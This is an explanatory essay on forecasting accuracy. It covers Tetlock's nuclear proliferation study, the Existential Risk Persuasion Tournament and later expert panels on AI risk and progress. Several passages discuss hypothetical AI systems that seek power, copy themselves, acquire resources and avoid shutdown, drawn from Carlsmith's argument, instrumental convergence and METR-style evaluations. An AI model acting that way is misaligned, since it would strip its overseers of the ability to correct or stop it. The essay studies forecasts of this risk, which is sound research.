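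In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast stresses technical knowledge. Someone who follows the news about Iran will probably still misread important details of its nuclear program, and people without technical training tend to underestimate how hard it is to make a bomb. Border disputes are easier for outsiders to understand. This could explain why the generalists gave higher probabilities to Egypt and Saudi Arabia. It doesn't explain the forecast for Japan, which has plenty of nuclear engineers. The specialists must have been thinking about what Japan's government wanted when they put it at 5%.

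According to Tetlock and colleagues, Etel Solingen (2024) offers an explanation of that kind in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*. She thinks the generalists reasoned like neorealists, who explain world politics mainly by states' need to protect themselves. On this theory, a country with dangerous neighbors can't rely on its allies forever and will eventually want its own bomb. In 1963, John F. Kennedy projected 25 or more nuclear powers, but by 2023 there were only nine. Solingen thinks the specialists had a richer model, which also included domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military force.

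Her theory implies that the generalists' forecasts should have been too high for eight countries: Taiwan, Egypt, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Iran. They were higher than the specialists' forecasts for six of them. But they were also higher for the 12 other candidates, including countries such as Brazil and Nigeria that fit the theory much less well. And they were about 20 points lower for India, Pakistan and North Korea, where a neorealist would have expected a bomb. A simpler explanation is that the generalists knew less about every country, so their forecasts stayed closer to the average. Both explanations could be partly right.

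Tetlock and colleagues like Solingen's idea because it makes the better forecasters look like foxes and the worse ones like hedgehogs. The study didn't measure thinking style, so this is a guess.

The specialists' knowledge may have been fairly simple. Tetlock and colleagues quote a forecaster who wrote in 1997 that many states could build the bomb but powerful forces deterred them. This forecaster worried most about South Asia and North Korea, where he or she thought nationalism was stronger than sanctions, and estimated that North Korea was 5 to 10 years from a weapon. North Korea tested one nine years later. Judging by their forecasts, most of the proliferation specialists reasoned this way, unlike most outsiders.

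The researchers suspect that four questions would reproduce much of this judgment. Does the country have an active weapons program? Does it think its survival is at stake? Could alliances or treaties reassure it? Could sanctions, strikes or economic help persuade it to stop? They suggest testing whether a checklist like this turns generalists into "instant experts". If it worked, generalists could get most of the benefit of specialist knowledge in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to know the field well enough to write the list.

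### How much can so few forecasters show?

At most 15 of the forecasters were proliferation specialists, and they classified themselves. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they would rather have used something like a professional exam to identify specialists. The forecasters also had to choose either 0 or 10% for unlikely events, and 65% of all answers were zero, so the data can't distinguish a one-in-twenty risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

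The number of events is even smaller. Only one candidate went nuclear within five years of a forecast (Pakistan, after the 1997 round), so the specialists' 0.98 at that range depends on a single country. The 25-year result depends on three. For North Korea, the average specialist forecast was 72% and the average generalist forecast 52%. The country did test a weapon, so those forecasts score 0.08 and 0.23. If its government had collapsed in the 1990s, as some forecasters thought likely, they would have scored 0.52 and 0.27.

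The calculated chance of luck alone producing the specialists' advantage in proliferation is less than 1 in 1,000. The true chance must be higher, though it is hard to say by how much, because the calculation treats 126 scores as independent. Those scores come from 42 questions, each asked for three overlapping periods, and several countries appear in both 1988 and 1997.

The researchers tested whether different outcomes would have changed the result. Counting Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 slightly increases the specialists' advantage, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, because they had rated Iran more likely than the generalists had to become one. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed Iran, the advantage would have fallen to 0.36. In their later reply, the researchers write that it "would vanish fast" if a nuclear Iran set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond.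 Their own figures don't support this for the Arab world, so nuclear weapons would have to spread much more widely for the advantage to vanish.

A skeptic could also say that the questions were too easy, because anyone who read a good newspaper could rule out Sweden or Argentina. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the specialists still did better when counting only the three countries that went nuclear. That answer is weak by itself, since a person who gave every country a 100% chance of going nuclear would get a perfect score. It is more convincing that the specialists still did better when the hard cases also included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, none of which went nuclear.

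The researchers also raise the possibility that the specialists won by luck, since anyone who compares specialists with generalists on enough subjects will find some where the specialists win by chance. They made only two comparisons in this study, but Tetlock had made many more in earlier work. They suggest repeating the exercise for 2024 to 2049.

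## Why do AI specialists and superforecasters disagree about catastrophe?

Tetlock had to wait 25 years to finish scoring the nuclear forecasts made in 1997. In 2022, he and his colleagues collected forecasts about dangers through the end of this century, including AI. The AI specialists thought human extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and most of that gap remained after four months of argument.

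### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, an economist who led the project with Tetlock and others, described it in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People who wanted estimates of these risks had often relied on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%. Karger and Tetlock wanted estimates from many people answering the same precisely defined questions.

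Everyone estimated how likely each danger was to cause a catastrophe, and how likely it was to cause extinction, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Participants also answered some of 45 other questions, many about the next few years, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost.

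Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with all the expert fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

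The experts were volunteers. The organizers advertised for them in places including the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading threat. Two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

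Peter McCluskey, the blogger who reviewed Tetlock's book, took part in the XPT as a superforecaster. He wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. If his teams were typical, the tournament's "AI experts" were mostly AI risk researchers, and their median is weak evidence of the views of capabilities researchers.

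Relying on volunteers may have biased both groups. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters also told him they would rather do crossword puzzles than take part, because they thought the experts were wrong. The true gap could therefore be wider than the one the XPT found. It could also be narrower, if AI specialists who think the danger is silly stayed away too.

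### The estimates

These are the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. For a specific danger, the "experts" are the specialists in that danger.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
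| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | About the same |

The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI.

The experts' median estimate is about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe from AI and about eight times for extinction. So the groups disagree mostly about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all, and much less about whether such a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone. In their written explanations, teams with low extinction estimates stressed how hard it would be to find and kill every isolated community. One team noted that uncontacted tribes alone probably number about 10,000 people, twice the threshold for extinction.

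The experts and superforecasters agreed about the danger in the last row of the table, which counts against Karger's earlier idea that the experts might give higher probabilities to every danger. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups had a base rate to work from. The groups disagreed about dangers with no such record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological and nuclear risks. Arguments about AI can't fully explain this, so part of the disagreement must come from something more general, such as how fragile people think civilization is.

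The exact numbers deserve little trust. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When it showed them a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million. Some of them just picked the lowest number on the list, but the experiment shows how easily the wording of a question can change an answer about a small risk. Nobody has tried it on superforecasters or specialists. They may be less suggestible, but the background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and these could have influenced their answers.

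Both groups read the same questions and the same material, so the wording alone can't explain why they differed. It could still explain why both medians are between 0.1% and 10% rather than far lower.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

An ordinary scoring rule gives forecasters almost no reason to think hard about a question like this. Nobody would be left to reward if AI killed everyone, and if humanity survives to 2100, the two groups will score almost the same, since survival is only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate as on the AI experts'. Even if a forecaster expected to be alive and paid in 2100, answering 0.38% when the true risk is 3% would worsen her expected Brier score by only 0.0007.

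Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to dangers where feedback is so slow. They propose adding reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. For questions with deadlines after 2030, XPT participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say, with the closest predictions scoring best.

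The idea depends on forecasters having no easier way to predict one another than to work out the right answer. Suppose a forecaster has to guess the median answer of a careful, well-informed group that she can't talk to. Her best approach is probably to study the evidence carefully herself, because she expects the group to do the same. In the XPT, though, participants spent months reading their teammates' forecasts, which they could use to predict everyone else's.

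Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This would favor the low estimates if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the distant future well. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds for forecasts out to 2100. The superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Many superforecasters have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may have known what their friends would say.

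The method also cannot detect an error that a whole group shares. If the true risk were 5% and nearly every superforecaster said 0.4%, the person who predicted that they would say 0.4% would score best.

Reciprocal scores measure how well people understand those who disagree with them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake about other people's opinions doesn't mean they were wrong about AI.

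### Four months of argument

Karger hoped the two groups would converge once they had heard each other's arguments. But the abstract of *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", and the abstract of the 2025 paper reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, although the superforecasters moved away from the experts, whose final figure was still about eight times as high. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. Some of it may have come from the news during those months rather than from anything a superforecaster said.

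Many participants blamed the format. McCluskey thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement had similar complaints. One spent about 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics, then waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by the time they came. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another kept wanting to set up calls, and doubted that such a complicated subject could be discussed well in comment threads.

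A reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Forecasting tournaments are a hobby for many superforecasters, but experts don't usually spend a summer on them. The dropouts therefore included many experts who could have argued for worrying about AI.

Distrust between the groups was another obstacle. Karger describes exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as more hype after decades of exaggerated promises. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he wasn't ready to explain why this time was different. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work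 of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the problem began to look solvable. But he suspected that this person had other doubts the two never discussed.

The superforecasters saw that the experts had no record of accurate forecasts, while the experts saw that the superforecasters had earned theirs on elections and commodity prices, which have little in common with a new technology. Neither group's scores so far give the other much reason to defer, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions that closed by mid-2025.

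People who start far apart can also accept the same evidence, reason correctly, and still not converge. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 0.1%, and both accept a new argument that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The first should move to 40% and the second to 0.2%. They agree about the argument, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 points to about 40. To close it, they would have to treat each other's opinions as evidence, which requires each to consider the other a good judge of the question.

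Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favor the explanation that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when the result was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong.

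That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits an honest belief that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable. Someone with that belief would expect roughly the same next two years as everyone else, but a much worse 2080. Karger himself says in the interview that an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line near its beginning.

### Do they expect different technology?

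Both groups expected very capable AI this century, so the superforecasters' low estimates can't be explained by doubt that it was coming. The median year for an AI system that passed a long list of ability tests was 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. For an AI having written three *New York Times* bestsellers, the forecasts were 2038 and 2050.

They differed much more about what such systems would do to the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave it 2% or 3%. According to Karger's summary of the discussions, people with low estimates of AI risk also expected regulation and caution to keep dangerous systems out of use, and were more optimistic that developers would learn to align AI with human values. People with high estimates expected companies and governments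 to keep giving the systems more control as they improved.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor, arrives by 2070. If the disagreement were about whether such AI is coming, this assumption should have removed most of it. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure had been nine times as high as the superforecasters' and was still six times as high. When the deadline moved to 2200, the answers were 3% and 7%, so the experts' figure was little more than twice as high. (Only 21 to 23 AI experts answered, and the survey's definition of extinction was looser.)

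### Trying again with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the reasons for the disagreement by bringing together a smaller group for longer. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks reading, writing to each other and talking on video calls. The worried group were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested them. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

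The worried and skeptical participants estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The worried group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three said this was because the public and policymakers had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

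Weak engagement can't easily explain this result. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well. A thousand hours might have worked better, but as Karger says, nothing in the project suggests it.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. Most of their cruxes would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would be less worried if there were no such finding by 2030, because years of progress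 would have passed without the ability appearing.

The institute calculated how much learning the answer would narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair, one from each group. The gap was expected to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so the crux accounted for about 5% of their disagreement. Other popular topics, such as AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, accounted for less.

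For the most part, different questions would change each group's mind. The worried participants would learn most from questions about alignment, such as whether alignment research was succeeding. The skeptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power. Research that resolved one group's doubts might therefore not change the other group's views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be sensible, if peers would change their minds only because of important news, or it could be conformity.

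A weak result for any single crux isn't surprising. The institute points out that if one question about the next few years could remove most of a disagreement this large, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The cruxes may add up to more than 5%, but the institute didn't ask how people would respond to several answers at once. The results therefore show only that these participants expected no single answer to resolve their disagreement, and events before 2030 could still narrow it.

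### A disagreement about when

The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The worried participants gave a 40% chance that in that time AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for most people, and the skeptics gave 30%. Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform humans in at least 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%.

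This comparison uses a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes, and either could explain the agreement. In another of the project's questions, the groups estimated the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, a much milder outcome than a collapse that lasts a million years. Their medians were 32% and 1%. The groups were still far apart on a milder disaster with the same deadline, so the longer period probably explains much of the agreement. But the question covered only deaths, so it doesn't show how far the groups disagree about worlds where people survive in misery.

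The skeptics mostly thought that AI would take a long time to become powerful enough to threaten humanity. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do that much harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people.

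These dates reflected different assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of mammoths and other large animals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps of logic, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

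Both groups start from a kind of base rate, but they disagree about which one applies. Superforecasters have done well by assuming that the next year will be much like the last, and Tetlock's experts did badly by expecting too much change. But a rule that has worked for elections and border disputes over a few years could fail completely for an unprecedented technology, and people using it could not foresee that from the rule's past success.

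Skeptics still took the risk from AI seriously. Several called a 1% risk high, and one thought policy should be the same whether the chance of disaster was 1% or 25%. In the XPT, too, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks.

A reader who is more worried about AI than the skeptics objected that an AI could take control of the world without making humanity extinct or shrinking the economy. He thought the project's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected. The institute replied that it had struggled to define a takeover precisely enough to forecast. The estimates from both the XPT and the later project therefore leave out some of what many AI risk researchers fear.

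### Neither group is uniform

The AI experts in the XPT finished with a median of 3%, while the worried experts in the later project started at 25%. The later project's definition also included permanent collapse, but this explains little of the difference because a collapse that lasts a million years is nearly as extreme as extinction. The project's organizers had picked people who were worried, and two other domain experts joined the skeptics, so the "expert" estimate of AI risk depends on which experts are quoted.

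Superforecasters also differ about AI risk, and McCluskey was one of the more worried. A commenter on the XPT announcement pointed out that some forecasters with outstanding recent records, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample, and that people who already worry about AI are more likely to notice such cases.

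In 2023, Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to review *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and to give their own probabilities for its premises. Carlsmith divides the danger into six steps and estimates how likely each one is by 2070 if the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
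| People can build AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| AI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| All six together | 5% | 0.8% | 18% |

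The superforecasters typically arrived at a lower figure than Carlsmith's 5%, but they differed among themselves. The last two columns are only an illustration of how easily that can happen. If one person is 15 points above Carlsmith at each step and another is 15 points below, they don't seem to disagree very much, but their final answers differ by a factor of more than twenty. A superforecaster and an AI risk researcher could therefore differ by a factor of ten without strongly disputing any one claim.

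Dividing an argument into steps can also mislead. If people hesitate to give any step a probability above 80% or 90%, multiplying enough steps together will make almost anything look unlikely. A skeptic could answer that people also hesitate to give probabilities near zero, so a disaster that depends on one nearly impossible step can look too likely.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI specialists for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found a similar division among them. One cluster treated AI as a tool that people can control, and the other treated it as an agent that people may be unable to control. About 78% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as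 resources and their own survival. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

This correlation would appear even if the arguments persuaded nobody, though someone who worries about AI could take it as evidence that people become concerned once they understand the arguments. Suppose that 30 of 100 AI researchers are worried to begin with. Twenty of them read about AI safety because it matters to them, 7 of the other 70 also read about it, and nobody changes their mind. About 74% of the readers would be worried, compared with 14% of those who didn't read. The correlation would be stronger still if some researchers found the first few articles silly and stopped reading before they learned the vocabulary.

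Separating insight from selection would require choosing researchers at random, having them study the arguments, and comparing their later estimates with those of researchers who had not. The adversarial collaboration came closer to this than Field's survey, because it had skeptics study the arguments. After a median of 80 hours, their estimate had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, which counts against the idea that skeptics just haven't heard the case. But the organizers had chosen those skeptics because they disagreed strongly with the worried group, and most had already been through the XPT without being persuaded. People new to the arguments might respond differently.

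## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate?

The AI specialists and superforecasters in the XPT didn't settle their disagreement about extinction, but they also made forecasts about the following few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (the total probably counts each deadline as a separate question). These 38 covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The specialists did better on the AI questions, but the two groups tied across all 38.

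### Four questions about AI

The clearest difference was on four questions about how well AI systems would do in tests and competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability that each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
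| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How much this favors the experts depends on whether we treat the four results as independent or as a single result. If they were independent, we could multiply their probabilities, which would give the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500 under the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters'. Someone who initially thought either group equally likely to understand AI progress better would then be more than 98% sure that it was the experts.

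But the results weren't independent. Language models improved faster than either group expected, and that improvement raised the scores on all four tests. If we treat the four results as one, to which the experts gave a probability of 24.6% and the other group 9.7%, it was only about 2.5 times as likely if the experts were right, and the same person should be 72% sure. The right figure is somewhere between 72% and the earlier one, probably closer to 72%.

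*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier competition with a similar result, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated about benchmark scores, while superforecasters still underestimated the scores. This is some extra support for the specialists, but like the later evidence it comes from benchmarks, and the two periods overlap.

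If McCluskey was right that the XPT's AI experts were mostly AI risk researchers, the four results are modest evidence that AI risk researchers forecast progress better than superforecasters did. They provide little evidence about capabilities researchers, few of whom seem to have taken part.

### Why the groups tied overall

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

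In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. AI moved fast and climate technology didn't, so the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Tetlock's first study found something similar in politics, where specialists expected more change than dilettantes did. Two fields are too few to establish that specialists generally expect too much of their own field. But if they do, their success on AI is weaker evidence of their insight, since the same habit would produce the better forecast for any technology that happened to advance quickly.

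The four AI questions also have limited influence on an average of 38 questions. If we treat every question as yes-or-no for simplicity, the probabilities in the table would give the experts an average Brier score of 0.58 on the AI questions and the superforecasters 0.82 (lower is better). The superforecasters would then match the experts overall if they did only about 0.03 better per question on the other 34.

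The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse than either group, scoring at about the third percentile of participants. This resembles Tetlock's original result, in which specialists and dilettantes tied and both beat undergraduates.

Individual experts and superforecasters were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot, so its good overall result is no reason to expect AI to stop improving.

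Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is more than five times the largest gap between groups. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.

### Did the more accurate forecasters worry less?

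The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was related to their views about the dangers of this century. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. We might have expected the most accurate participants in general to give low estimates of AI risk if the superforecasters' low estimates came from better judgment, or high estimates if the worried participants saw the future more clearly.

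This rules out a strong link in either direction, at least among the participants. Their scores therefore don't justify dismissing either the worried participants or the skeptics as bad forecasters.

A weak link could still exist. With 169 participants, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Scores on 38 questions also depend partly on luck, which makes any real correlation look weaker. If half of the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14.

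The two sides might also score about the same on short-range forecasts because the most worried participants had extreme views only about the distant future. Similar forecasts for 2025 would get similar scores, whichever side is right about 2100.

Questions that close in 2030 may be more informative. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, it would count heavily against the superforecasters, since the experts thought it nine times as likely. It would hardly count against the experts if he doesn't, because the superforecasters thought that outcome only 1.09 times as likely as the experts did.

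### AI and biology

Forecasters in two later studies made opposite mistakes about how much AI could do in biology. In the first, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, a few months after they made their forecasts.

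According to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8%. Both superforecasters and experts had expected AI to take until about 2030 to reach abilities like this, so the result doesn't favor either group, and expertise in virology did not, on its own, help people predict AI's progress in the field.

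The experts had also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. But when the institute asked a sample of 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak after o3 had passed the test, the median was again 0.3%. This may be because different people had different views, or because forecasters change their minds less than they expect to.

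That second sample took part in the study that went the other way. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some of them to use language models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, report what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists expected:

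| Novices who would complete all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Everyone expected the language models to help, but the models made no significant difference. The superforecasters were closest and made up 10 of the 15 most accurate individuals. The other five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists.

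The virologists' largest mistake, however, was in their forecast for novices who had only the internet. They expected 30% to succeed, more than four times the true figure. Their median forecast was 10 percentage points higher for novices with AI, an increase similar to everybody else's (the superforecasters' was 8 points). So they seem to have misjudged how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, perhaps because they have done it for so long.

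The samples were small, and a gap as large as the one between the superforecasters and the specialists in the language-model group could arise by chance about one time in four. The gap is still a reason not to treat the benchmark results as a general rule. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. A group that usually expects a lot from AI will look more accurate on the first kind of question and less accurate on the second.

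### The difference between the groups since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, employees of AI companies, economists and policy researchers, so capabilities researchers are much better represented than they seem to have been in the XPT.

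In the first three rounds, these professions gave very similar forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found significant differences in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. An economist forecasting AI progress is something like one of Tetlock's dilettantes, and her forecasts looked much like a computer scientist's. If their forecasts are nearly the same, their accuracy scores will be too, though this doesn't show whether either is accurate.

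Some early results suggest that the whole panel underestimates AI progress. In late 2025, panelists forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed in December.

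The miss was smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant about two. Earlier models had solved just one each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI systems had solved collectively.

In spring 2026, the panel made forecasts about METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours completes about four in five software tasks that take a person three hours. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians, to which the table adds a forecast from an earlier round:

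| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| An 80% time horizon of 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This represented more than 80% of the increase that the median expert had expected by the end of the year, with more than seven months left. Both medians will probably be too low, and they differ by only six minutes, so we will learn almost nothing from the outcome about which group forecasts better.

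Superforecasters in this panel expect slightly faster progress than the experts on three of these four milestones, and almost the same on the fourth. In 2022, the superforecasters in the XPT expected slower progress than the experts. The two groups still differ on some questions, and where they differed in the late 2025 survey, the experts usually expected more progress. But the superforecasters have raised their expectations more. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half.

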